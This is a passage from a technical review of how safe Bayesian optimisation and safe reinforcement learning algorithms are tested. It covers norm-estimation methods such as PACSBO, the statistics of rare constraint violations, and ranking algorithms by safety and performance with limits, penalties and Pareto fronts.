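In further tests, Fiedler and colleagues gave both algorithms a wrong model. They made the length scale four times too long, then five times too short, and then used a squared exponential kernel on functions from a rougher kernel, the Matérn. Using the wrong kernel mattered little as long as the length scale was right. The overlong length scale caused violations for Real-β-SafeOpt, but the preprint's figures for them are inconsistent, because the rate across all runs (12.57%) cannot be higher than the rate on the worst function (9.43%).

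None of these errors could make LoSBO unsafe, because its safety rule does not use the model. The paper does not include the corresponding test for LoSBO, which would set L too low. An L that is too low can make LoSBO certify unsafe decisions, as it can with SafeOpt.

The argument for LoSBO is therefore mainly that L is easier to know than the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make this case in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, for engineers tuning a controller on a running machine. They know of no way to derive a norm bound from what engineers usually know, and conclude that, for now, nobody can ensure that algorithms relying on one are safe in practice. L, a limit on how fast performance changes with a setting, has a plain meaning, and an engineer might get it from physics or a detailed simulation. Engineers still have to judge case by case whether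 to trust that limit, and the paper reports no new experiments on it.

### Learning the norm, or doing without it

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate the norm from the measurements instead. The norm of the posterior mean is a natural first estimate, but it tends to approach the true norm from below, which is the dangerous direction. PACSBO corrects it as follows:

1. A neural network, trained on SafeOpt runs on artificial functions with known norms, turns the norms of the posterior means so far into an estimate B. It also takes into account how densely the run has sampled.
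2. PACSBO generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their average norm.
3. If B is below this average plus a statistical margin, PACSBO generates more functions and checks again. If B still fails once it reaches a set maximum number, PACSBO multiplies B by a safety factor.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required B to be at least 5.7 after 5 measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for the area around its measurements, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere.

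The theorem for this estimate assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Whether they do depends on how large the user lets the functions' weights be, so the user still has to guess something related to the norm, though no longer the norm itself. A proof that the whole algorithm is safe remains future work.

The published simulations favour PACSBO. They compare individual runs of PACSBO and SafeOpt on functions with a norm of 2, generated from the kernel that PACSBO assumes. SafeOpt was given a norm bound of either 10 or 0.4. It explored more slowly than PACSBO with the bound of 10 and made unsafe choices with the bound of 0.4. PACSBO stayed safe in the second case even though its random functions also had very small weights. This was probably due to its neural network, because a check against such smooth functions is easy to pass. The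 simulations do not include SafeOpt with the correct bound of 2, so they don't show how close PACSBO comes to the performance possible when the norm is known.

The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025) works for any noise that a computer can simulate, but it must still be given the norm, which is 1 in all its experiments. It simulates noise values and uses the largest as its bound. With one function and the published settings, this requires 71 values in the first round.

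With uniform noise, it performed about as well as standard SafeOpt on a random function with the correct norm. The second test used noise with occasional extreme values whose scale was a fifth of the setting a, and here standard SafeOpt made unsafe choices. SafeOpt ran with its noise parameter R set to 0.00001. At a = 0.5 the noise scale is 0.1, ten thousand times larger, so ordinary normal noise of that size could also have caused unsafe choices. The test shows that a badly wrong noise model is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the extreme values contributed.

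Tokmak and colleagues published a method in April 2026 that avoids the norm. It treats f as a random draw from a distribution that the user can sample, generates many functions from that distribution, adjusts them to fit the data, and uses their highest and lowest values at each decision as the confidence bounds. For a grid of 1,000 decisions, the basic theory requires 21,338 such functions. A refinement that counts how many of them determine the bounds reduced this to 674 in one example. The distribution can include functions with sudden jumps, which ordinary kernels handle badly.

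The synthetic test was a single run of 30 trials, in which the algorithm found the best decision without a violation. The test function appears to come from the same family of random cosine sums that the algorithm sampled. If so, it has the same limits as the other draws from an assumed model at the start of this section. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's, because it allows a 10% chance of a violation in each round. If every round independently had a 10% risk, only 4% of 30-round runs would be free of violations.

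### Turning a standard function into a safe one

Standard optimisation functions have the advantage that nobody designed them around a particular algorithm's kernel. They have no safety threshold, however, so the experimenter must add one. Kim and colleagues did this for their 2022 benchmark in four steps:

1. Divide the search space into a grid. They used 500 × 500 decisions on the square from −5 to 5.
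2. Set h at a chosen percentile of the values on the grid. At the 95th percentile, 95% of all decisions are unsafe.
3. Draw the starting points at random from decisions with f(x) ≥ h + 1.96σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A measurement at such a point then looks safe at least 97.5% of the time.
4. If the function has several peaks, choose which safe regions the starting points come from.

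Each algorithm then ran from the same 20 sets of starting points.

For the Sphere function, f(x) = −‖x‖², setting the threshold at the 95th percentile gives a safe disc that covers 5% of the square. The threshold is −1.59 and the disc's radius is 1.26. With σ = 0.1, the noise margin excludes a thin ring at the edge, so starting points come from the inner 88% of the disc. Changing the percentile changes the disc's size, but there is always one safe region with the optimum at its centre.

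The Styblinski-Tang function has peaks of 78.3, 64.2, 64.2 and 50.1 in the four corners of the square. The lowest peak joins its neighbours across passes at a height of 24.8, and the highest joins the two middle ones at 39.0. The threshold therefore controls the layout of the safe regions:

| Threshold | Safe regions |
|---|---|
| Below 24.8 | All four peaks connected |
| 24.8 to 39.0 | Lowest peak isolated, other three connected |
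| 39.0 to 50.1 | All four peaks isolated |

The 65th percentile isolates only the lowest peak, and the 75th isolates all four.

Where a run starts can matter more than the threshold. When the starting points were all on the lowest peak, none of the six algorithms left it at either threshold. The best decision they could reach was the top of that peak, so their regret against the best decision overall could not fall below 28.2. From one of the middle peaks, a safe path to the optimum exists only at the lower threshold. Modified Safe-UCB was the only algorithm to find the highest peak from there, and it made many unsafe choices along the way.

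An algorithm may not be able to cross a connected region in time. SafeOpt barely moved on this function because its Lipschitz constant had to be at least as large as the steepest slope on the square, about 244 per unit at a corner. At the pass between a middle peak and the highest one, the margin above the threshold is at most 39.0 − 24.8 = 14.2. Even a perfect measurement there certifies only decisions within 14.2/244 = 0.06 of that point. The peaks are more than 5 apart, so SafeOpt has little chance of crossing in 100 evaluations.

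Some settings change several things at once. Raising the threshold makes more of the square unsafe, but it also means the starting points must have higher values. This may be why the evolutionary algorithms found better decisions at the 75th percentile than at the 65th. More starting points gave most of the Gaussian process methods a better model and fewer violations. The evolutionary algorithms had more violations with ten starting points than with two, but their population size equalled the number of starting points, so the algorithm changed along with the problem.

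The same noise level can also be large on one function and negligible on another. A standard deviation of 0.1 is 6% of the distance from the threshold to the peak on Sphere, but less than 0.4% on Styblinski-Tang. Setting the threshold at a percentile fixes the share of unsafe decisions, but not how hard it is to tell them from safe ones. Scaling the noise to the distance from the threshold to the peak would make the two functions more comparable.

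Standard test functions don't guarantee an informative comparison. Fiedler and colleagues tested a grid-free version of LoSBO on standard functions of two and six variables and on a single-bump function of ten variables. They compared it only with random search, so the results show that it works in higher dimensions but not that it beats other safe methods there.

### Recorded data

Recorded data, such as the film ratings and spinal stimulation recordings in SafeOpt's first experiments, have irregularities that no kernel or formula produced, so they are a better test of whether a model suits an application. But an algorithm can choose only among decisions that someone has already tried, and people tend to avoid dangerous ones, so the data may contain too few unsafe decisions. The recorded value also usually has to serve as the true value, even if it is noisy. For example, a film rating given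 on a bad day counts as the user's real opinion, so a violation based on it shows only that the recorded value broke the safety limit.

### Physical systems

A trial on a real machine uses a realistic test function, but the function is unknown, so evaluators can't compute regret against the true optimum or coverage of the reachable set. They can still report the number of observed violations, the measured performance of each setting, the number of trials and the size of the certified set, though that set is only the algorithm's estimate of what is safe. They can also compare performance with a known alternative instead of the optimum, as StageOpt's clinical trial did with the physicians' choice.

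In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned the controller of a quadrotor drone using a SafeOpt-type algorithm with a fixed multiplier of 2. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such heuristics have worked in practice, but a good result on one drone cannot restore the guarantee that the heuristic gave up. On their random functions, the same multiplier was safe in 96% of runs, so we should expect a single run to be safe even if the method has a serious weakness on some functions.

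PACSBO's hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, as GoSafe's did. The test tuned two controller settings, and none of the 15 trials shown failed. If trials were independent and equally risky, an algorithm with an 18% chance of failure per trial would still complete 15 trials without a failure one time in 20.

The 2026 method tuned the same kind of pendulum for 20 trials, also without an observed violation. The pole swung much less under the final controller than under the first, which is good evidence of improvement because the comparison does not require knowing the optimum. Neither test ran another algorithm on the same pendulum, so neither shows that the new method was safer or faster than SafeOpt.

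The 2026 trial also reports the lowest constraint value measured in each round, which is more informative than a count of zero violations. The researchers assumed that noise never exceeded 0.05. If that is right, a measured margin above 0.05 means the true margin was positive, but if the measured margin was smaller, the measurement could have missed a violation.

Physical measurements can also show that the assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small. Suppose two settings 0.1 apart give readings of 0.9 and 0.4, and the noise in each reading is at most 0.05. The true values then differ by at least 0.4, so L must be at least 4. Checking every pair of measurements requires no extra trials, but it cannot prove that L is large enough, because the function may be steepest among settings that the algorithm correctly avoided.

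## Averaging over functions, starting points and random seeds

The result of a run depends on the test function, the safe starting set, the measurement noise and any random choices the algorithm makes, so experimenters average over many runs. But 10,000 runs spread over 100 functions give a much less precise average than one run on each of 10,000 functions.

### Four sources of variation

The experimenter chooses the function first and then chooses starting sets for it, because a decision that is safe on one function may be unsafe on another. The experimenter can then repeat the run from each starting set with new random seeds. These repeats differ in their noise and, for some algorithms, in the algorithm's own random choices, such as the mutations in an evolutionary algorithm. SafeOpt makes random choices only to break ties, so its runs from the same starting set differ almost entirely because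 of noise.

Kim and colleagues ran each algorithm once from each of 20 starting sets. They observed that the location of the starting set had relatively little effect on the Gaussian process methods, while the results of the evolutionary algorithm with violation avoidance varied considerably between runs. Because there was only one run per starting set, noise and random mutations could also explain that variation. Separating these causes would require several runs from each starting set.

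"Ten random seeds" may mean ten noise sequences on one function or ten new functions with one run each, so researchers should state what changes with the seed.

### The standard error of an average

Suppose a study uses F functions with S runs on each. Let σ_F be the standard deviation of the functions' true average results, and σ_S the standard deviation of single runs on the same function. The standard error of the overall average is then

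√(σ_F²/F + σ_S²/(F·S)).

More runs per function reduce only the error from variation between runs on the same function, not the error from variation between functions. With 100 functions, 100 runs on each, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both sources of variation, the standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.000025) ≈ 0.050. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would give √(0.5/10,000) ≈ 0.007, which makes the average look about seven times as precise as it is.

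The same 10,000 runs can be divided in other ways:

| Functions | Runs per function | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

A new function improves the precision of the average more than a repeated run does, unless new functions are expensive. If setting up a function costs as much as nine runs, and the standard deviation between functions equals that between runs on the same function, three runs per function give the smallest standard error for a given budget.

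If a study has A starting sets per function and N runs from each, the starting sets add a term of their own:

√(σ_F²/F + σ_A²/(F·A) + σ_N²/(F·A·N)).

In practice, the experimenter can average all the runs on each function, take the standard deviation of the F averages and divide it by √F. Those averages already contain the variation from every level, so there is no need to estimate each level's standard deviation separately.

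In Fiedler and colleagues' test of confidence intervals, the average failure rate of 27% has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, because the failure rates of the 100 functions had a standard deviation of 39 points. Treating the million datasets as independent would give a standard error of 0.045 points, nearly 90 times smaller.

The formula assumes that the functions are independent draws from the population of interest. Kim and colleagues' two test functions are not a random sample from any population, so the spread between runs can show only how well their results would repeat on those two functions.

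Functions can also be related to one another. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune the antennas of mobile networks. Their algorithm starts a new antenna's model with data (ten points by default) from the existing antenna whose behaviour correlates most strongly with the new one's. This can help because antennas in similar areas tend to behave alike. For the same reason, 20 antennas in one city may not count as 20 independent tests. If the average results for any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, all 20 together would be about as informative as two independent antennas. To generalise to other cities, a study should treat the city as the top level and test in several cities.

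### A guarantee for each function

Because SafeOpt's limit δ applies to each function separately, an average over functions can hide a broken guarantee. Suppose δ is 5% and an experiment covers 100 functions that all meet the assumptions. On 96 functions no run contains a violation, and on the other four every run does. The average violation rate is 4%, below δ, but the guarantee fails on four functions. A user whose problem resembles one of those four would get a violation every time.

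The 4% average would be acceptable only if the theorem treated f itself as a random draw, so the experimenter has to know which kind of guarantee they are testing before choosing what to average.

The average and the worst case together don't determine how many functions exceed the permitted limit. In Fiedler and colleagues' test with too low a norm bound, the average was 0.86% and the worst case 13.4%, which is consistent with anywhere from one to 72 functions above the permitted 1%.

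A study should therefore report how many functions have a share of unsafe runs above δ, or plot that share for every function in order. Fiedler and colleagues do something similar for performance, plotting a thin line for each function's average and a thick line for the overall average.

Some functions will have observed rates of unsafe runs above δ by chance, even if the algorithm keeps its guarantee. If each of 100 functions had a true rate of 5% and 100 runs, about three would show ten or more unsafe runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 100 functions below 5%, the study should flag only functions with at least 14 unsafe runs. A function with a true rate of 10% would then be flagged only about one time in eight. A study therefore needs many runs per function to test a guarantee, and many functions to estimate an average.

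With few runs per function, the worst observed rate is also likely to be too high. If 100 functions all had a true rate of 5% and only 20 runs each, there would be an 80% chance that at least one would have an observed rate of 20% or more. The experimenter can correct this by running the worst function again with new random seeds and estimating its rate from the new runs alone. The problem is negligible in Fiedler and colleagues' study because, with 10,000 runs per function, the standard error of the 13.4% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points.

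The safety guarantee of Bottero and colleagues covers every decision in the certified set, in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ for a given function. In a simulation where the function is known, an experimenter can check the whole certified set after each round, not just the decisions that the run tried. This check finds unsafe decisions that the algorithm has certified as safe but not yet tried, so it can expose a broken guarantee in fewer runs.

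### What zero violations can show

If each run has a probability p of containing a violation, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
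| 299 | just under 1% |

An algorithm that fails in 45% of its runs would still produce five clean runs in a row one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an algorithm's failure rate is below 5%, a study needs 59 clean runs with no failures.

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) popularised this "rule of three" in a medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule gives 3% for 100 clean runs, which is almost exact, but 60% for five, where the exact bound is 45%.

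*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* reports a violation rate of 0.000 ± 0.000 over five trials on a two-variable test function. The ± term is zero because all five trials had the same result, and it would also be zero for two matching trials. At 95% confidence, the data are compatible with up to a 45% chance that a run contains a violation. The study's three safe-set methods certify decisions in much the same way, so it is reasonable to pool their runs, but 15 runs without a violation still leave an upper bound of 18%.

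Counting single choices instead of whole trials makes the evidence look stronger, but it adds no information about the risk per trial. On a simulated fuselage with eight actuators, the study's main method chose 1,781 configurations across five trials, and none was unsafe. If these choices were independent, the upper bound on the risk of a violation would be 0.17% per choice. At that risk, a trial of about 356 choices would have a 45% chance of at least one violation.

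All five of those trials used the same initial fuselage shape. The study also tested ten shapes with five trials each, but its table of violations for the eight-actuator problem covers only one shape. Fifty trials without a violation would have lowered the bound to 6%, averaged over the shapes tested, but five trials per shape would still be too few to learn much about any one shape.

Nested data give a separate bound for each level. Fiedler and colleagues' million clean runs with the correct norm bound consist of 10,000 on each of 100 functions. For any one function, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, far below the permitted 1%. But up to 3% of functions generated in the same way could still break the guarantee, and another million runs on the same 100 functions would not lower that figure. The proof gives a reason to expect that no such functions exist, but a heuristic method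 has no such proof.

### How many functions and runs studies use

The table lists the simulated tests of six safe optimisation studies. The last column gives the 95% upper bound for one function if no run on it had a violation. This is the bound each design could support, whether or not the study found any violations.

| Study | Year | Functions | Runs per function and algorithm | Bound for one function if all runs were clean |
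|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, SafeOpt | 2015 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, StageOpt | 2018 | 30 per setting | 10 | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2022 | 2 | 20 per setting | 14% |
| Fiedler and colleagues, main comparison | 2024 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization*, test function | 2025, since revised | 1 | 5 | 45% |
| Tokmak and colleagues, norm-free method | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

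Only Fiedler and colleagues' design could confirm a failure probability of 1% on individual functions. The design was practical because the functions had a single variable and each run lasted 20 rounds. The two most recent studies in the table use the fewest runs, but both also include applied tests, where each run takes more resources. Although a real machine or a quantum computer may allow only a few trials, the same algorithm can be simulated many times on a function that is quick to evaluate. One or five runs are too few to support a claim about rare violations.

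The bound also doesn't account for how hard the test was. A given number of runs without violations is weaker evidence of safety if the runs start deep inside a large safe region than if they start near the safety threshold.

### Comparing algorithms on the same problems

Some functions are harder than others for every algorithm. If each algorithm gets its own random functions, one may look better only because its functions were easier. Giving both the same functions and starting sets removes this difference. In this made-up example, two algorithms each have an average regret for five shared functions:

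| Function | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.76 | 0.16 |

A beats B on every function, by an average of 0.16, and the standard error of the mean of the five paired differences is only 0.024. If the two columns came from separate sets of functions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.72, and a difference of 0.16 would be too small to distinguish from noise. Pairing the results by function therefore makes the comparison about 30 times as precise without any extra runs.

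Kim and colleagues' experiment has this advantage because all their algorithms shared the same starting sets. However, their plots of average performance show a separate standard error for each algorithm, and these error bars can overlap even when one algorithm did better from nearly every starting set. Plotting the differences between algorithms run from the same starting set would use the pairing.

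On the two-variable function, the quantum study's main method had a cumulative regret of 20.2 ± 26.6, compared with 82.8 ± 60.9 for a classical safe method, over five trials each. If the ± is a standard deviation, the difference is only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few trials. If both methods began from the same five sets of points, the paired differences could show whether the methods really differ, but the table gives only the separate averages.

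Pairing also works for violations. Suppose two algorithms each run once on the same 100 functions. Algorithm A has a violation on two functions, B has one on eight others, and neither does on the remaining 90. Only the ten functions where the outcomes differ provide evidence about which algorithm is safer. If the algorithms were equally safe, the violation on each of those ten would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time. These 100 paired runs are therefore not enough to establish which algorithm is safer, even though the violation rates are 2% and 8%.

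Experimenters can also share the noise by adding the same random error to both algorithms' measurements in each round. This usually helps less as the run goes on, because the algorithms start to try different decisions. With several runs per function, experimenters should first average the differences within each function, for the same reason as before.

### Bootstrap intervals

The standard error works poorly when results are very skewed, as regret often is. The bootstrap is an alternative that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data themselves. For nested data it works like this:

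1. Draw F functions at random from the F in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the runs on each function drawn, for both algorithms if the study compares two.
3. Calculate the result of interest, such as the average difference in regret.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The first step must draw whole functions. In the earlier example with 96 safe functions and four unsafe ones, this gives an interval of about 1% to 8% for the average violation rate. Drawing from the 10,000 runs individually would give 3.6% to 4.4%, because that treats 100 unsafe runs on one function as independent.

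In reinforcement learning, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a different version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. It keeps the set of tasks fixed and draws new samples of runs within each task. This suits a standard benchmark, where everyone uses the same tasks. The interval shows how much the score might change if someone repeated the experiment on those tasks, but it leaves out the uncertainty about other tasks. Safe optimisation studies with randomly generated functions are usually meant to support conclusions about functions that were not tested, so they should draw whole functions.

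The bootstrap only resamples the observed runs, so if none contains a violation, every new sample also has a violation rate of zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The exact bound from the previous pages is appropriate in that case. The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a few functions, because a set of five, for example, is unlikely to include the rare ones on which an algorithm fails.

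### Means, medians and the ± sign

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. A few extreme runs then have little influence. This is useful for comparing typical performance, but it can remove exactly the runs that matter for safety. Suppose 80 of 100 runs have no violation, and the other 20 each have a summed shortfall of 2.0:

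| Summary of the shortfall | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 |
| Median | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 2.0 |

The median and the interquartile mean would each have the same value even if no run had been unsafe. The mean is the right summary when total harm matters, such as the total cost of broken parts, and a high percentile shows how bad the worst runs are. For regret, reporting the median alongside the mean shows whether a few stuck runs dominate the average. The median alone would be misleading in Fiedler and colleagues' test with the correct norm bound, where 30% of runs never left their starting point but the median run did.

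A correctly calculated ± can mislead when events are rare. If 1 of 20 runs contains a violation, the rate is 5% and the usual 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, goes from −5% to 15%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The exact interval is 0.1% to 25%. A study should report the count, "1 of 20 runs", with an exact interval, and also the count for each function if the runs cover several.

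In the quantum study, ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a safety constraint had a violation rate of 0.392 ± 0.479, a range that also extends below zero. The test function has two equally good optima, one safe and one unsafe, and a method that ignores safety may settle at either. Two trials with a violation rate of 98% and three with a rate of zero would give almost exactly the published figures. If that is what happened, none of the five trials had a rate near the 39% average. Listing all five rates would have taken no more space than the published table.

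## Comparing algorithms on safety and performance together

The safest algorithm in a comparison often does not perform best, and the choice of measure can decide which algorithm looks better overall. Suppose three algorithms each run once for six rounds on the original eleven-decision example, starting from decision 2 with L = 1 and ε = 0. The optimum is decision 7, worth 2.9, and only decision 10 is unsafe.

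- A repeats decision 2 in every round.
- B tries decisions 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in that order.
- C tries decisions 2, 7, 10, 9, 6 and 3 in that order.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final simple regret | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative regret | 1.8 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Coverage without stopping | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Coverage before the first violation | 10% | 60% | 20% |
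| Cumulative regret before the first violation | 1.8 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

A and B tie on violations, while B and C tie on final simple regret. A has the lowest cumulative regret, and B has the best coverage. If runs stop at the first violation, C has the lowest cumulative regret instead, but only because its run ends early.

A has the lowest cumulative regret only because the horizon is short. If B and C chose decision 7 in every later round, B would overtake A in round 18 and C would overtake A in round 24.

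### Regret in stopped runs

C's total regret of 0.3 covers two rounds, while the other totals cover six. Averaging per round does not make the comparison fair, because the stop removed C's four worst rounds. C averages 0.15 per round, against 0.30 for A and 0.87 for B. An algorithm that made an unsafe choice in round 1 would have zero regret.

One remedy for simple regret is to carry the last value forward, as with coverage. C had already found the optimum when it stopped, so its simple regret stays at zero through round 6 and it ties with B. This is reasonable if the user can keep the best setting found, as a patient could after a trial ends early, but not if the violation destroys the only machine. Carrying the value forward penalises a failure only for the progress the run might still have made, so a run that finds the optimum early by luck receives no penalty for a later violation.

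Kim and colleagues plot the average best value over all 100 evaluations even when a budget of zero violations ends runs early, so they probably carry the last value forward. Their plots of individual runs show which runs ended in a violation, but the average does not.

Another remedy is to charge a fixed loss for every missing round. C then has a cumulative regret of 0.3 plus four times the loss, counting the round of the violation as missing:

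| Loss per missing round | C's total | C's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, as if C had gone back to decision 2 | 1.5 | First |
| 1.0 | 4.3 | Second |
| 3.0, the regret of decision 10 | 12.3 | Third |

The experimenter can therefore put C in any position by choosing the loss. The penalty also grows with the horizon. At a loss of 1.0 per round, the same violation in round 3 adds a penalty of 4 in a six-round run and 98 in a 100-round run. A single fixed penalty for each stopped run avoids this, but then the penalty is the same whether the run stops in round 3 or round 99.

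A study can avoid inventing a loss for unfinished runs by reporting regret only for finished runs, along with the share of runs that finished. But the finished runs may be the easy ones. Suppose two algorithms are run on the same 100 functions. Any completed run has a final regret of 0.1 on the 50 easy functions and 1.0 on the 50 hard ones. A cautious algorithm completes every run and averages 0.55. A reckless one completes every easy run but only ten of the hard ones, so it averages 0.25 over its 60 finished runs. Its reported regret is less than half the cautious algorithm's, even though it did not achieve lower regret on any function.

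Comparing the two only on the 60 functions that both completed gives 0.25 for each, which removes the false advantage. But this leaves out the 40 functions on which the reckless algorithm failed. The experimenter can include them without choosing a loss for stopped runs by ranking every stopped run below every completed one and comparing the algorithms function by function. The reckless algorithm then ties on 60 functions and loses on 40.

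### Safety first, performance second

The simplest way to compare algorithms on both safety and performance is to set a limit on violations, reject every algorithm that exceeds it and rank the rest by performance. With a limit of zero, C is rejected, even though it found the optimum in round 2 and B took until round 6. B then ranks first on final simple regret, while A ranks first on cumulative regret.

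*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that extends OpenAI's Safety Gym, applies this rule in its results table. It shows algorithms that exceed the cost limit in grey and those that stay within it in black, except for the one with the highest reward within the limit, which is in green. Readers can therefore still see how much reward the rejected algorithms achieved.

*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* similarly compares regret among the safe methods. In a single trial of 500 rounds, the classical safe method had a cumulative regret of 41.0, and the quantum one had 8.4. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which ignored the safety constraint, also had fairly low cumulative regret, but the paper cautions that its run violated the constraint. The paper's table lists both kinds of regret beside the violation rate, so readers can check this.

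The meaning of "safe" depends on what the limit applies to. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests controllers that learn from recorded data. Like earlier work, it divides a controller's average cost per episode by the cost limit and calls the controller safe if the result is at most 1. The paper notes that this test constrains the average and does not show that every state was safe. With a limit of 25, a controller that has no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it passes with a score of 0.96.

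A sharp limit also makes the ranking sensitive to chance. Suppose a controller's true score is 0.95 and its scores in single episodes have a standard deviation of 0.3. Its average over ten episodes will exceed the limit of 1 about 30% of the time. It would then rank below every controller that passed, including any that barely did the task. Reporting each algorithm's distance from the limit with an error bar lets readers recognise such cases.

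An experimenter could rank algorithms by the number of violations instead of setting a limit, and use performance only to break ties. This is harder to defend, because one extra violation in a million runs would outweigh any difference in performance.

### A price for each violation

Another rule adds a penalty λ to the regret for each violation. The ranking then depends on which regret the experimenter uses. With final simple regret, B ranks first at any positive λ, because C's regret is no lower and C has a violation. With cumulative regret over six rounds, A ranks first whatever the penalty.

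Neither measure rewards C for finding the optimum early. Adding up the simple regret after each round does. This total is relevant if a factory uses the best setting found so far on its other machines while the search continues. It is 1.8 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so the penalised scores are

A: 1.8, B: 1.5, C: 0.3 + λ.

C has the lowest score if λ is below 1.2, and B does if λ is above 1.2. The penalty can also depend on how far a decision falls below the threshold. C's shortfall was 0.1, so B and C would tie at a penalty of 12 per unit of shortfall.

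Sometimes the trade-off can be expressed in practical units such as days, which an operator can judge more easily than they can choose a value for λ. Castell Blasco and Bouton note that measuring one antenna setting in a live mobile network can take a day. If the decisions in the example were antenna settings, C would find the best one four days earlier than B but commit one violation, which might mean a day of poor coverage for some users.

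If each violation carries a fixed penalty, good enough performance can outweigh any number of violations. VentureBeat (2019) quotes OpenAI on the same problem in training a self-driving car. If the reward for each trip is high enough, a car with a fixed penalty for collisions may not avoid them. OpenAI's alternative was to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the penalty until the car met it. Comparing algorithms this way means returning to a safety limit.

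### Pareto fronts

Comparing algorithms with a Pareto front requires neither a limit on safety violations nor a weight for trading them off against performance. One algorithm dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and performance and better on at least one of them. The front contains the algorithms that no other algorithm dominates.

If performance is the sum of the simple regrets, B dominates A, since neither has a violation and B has less regret. B and C are both on the Pareto front because B is safer and C performs better. If performance is instead final simple regret or coverage, B dominates both A and C, while under cumulative regret A dominates both B and C. The experimenter must therefore choose the performance measure before drawing the front, and the front does not determine which of the algorithms on it to use.

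How ties are treated matters especially in safe optimisation, where several algorithms often have no violations. Some definitions remove an algorithm from the front only if another is strictly better on both measures. Under these definitions, A would stay on the front alongside B and C, because no algorithm can have fewer than zero violations. An algorithm that always repeats the worst safe decision would stay on the front for the same reason.

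### SafeOR-Gym and a range of weights

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) combine a Pareto front with a weighted score. Their benchmark contains nine environments for operations research tasks such as scheduling power generators, managing stock and blending chemicals. They trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms and measured each final controller's average reward and constraint violation over ten episodes. Violations during training do not affect these scores, but the same method would work with violations from a safe optimisation run.

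For each environment, the comparison has three steps:

1. Find the Pareto-efficient algorithms, which the paper defines as those that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violation.
2. Scale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1, and calculate S = αR − (1 − α)C for each efficient algorithm. R is the scaled reward, C the scaled violation and α the weight on reward. Repeat this for 101 values of α from 0 to 1.
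3. Name as best the algorithm that has the highest score for the largest share of the weights.

S depends only on safety at α = 0 and only on reward at α = 1. Plotting S against the weight α shows where the ranking changes. In two of the eight test cases in the main comparison, a single algorithm was on the front, so it ranked first at every weight. The other six had between two and five algorithms on the front, and the best of these depended on the weight.

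The table shows the number of environments in which each algorithm stayed within a cost budget of 25, was on the front, and was named best. Two algorithms tied for best in one environment.

| Algorithm | Within the cost budget | On the front | Named best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| OnCRPO | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SACLag | 2 | 4 | 2 |
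| SACPID | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DDPGLag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

TRPOLag, which limits how much each update can change the controller and adjusts its penalty for violations as it learns, leads in every column. The order of the other algorithms depends on the ranking rule. CPO is second by the number of environments in which it kept to the budget, but it never had the best weighted score. SACLag kept to the budget in only two environments but had the best weighted score in two. Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best at both reward and safety in every environment.

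A relative ranking has a winner even when every algorithm performs poorly. The study therefore also tests whether any algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward with a violation below 25. An optimisation solver could calculate the best possible reward because most of the environments contain no randomness. No algorithm passed in three of the eight test cases, although TRPOLag ranked first in two of these and FOCOPS in the third.

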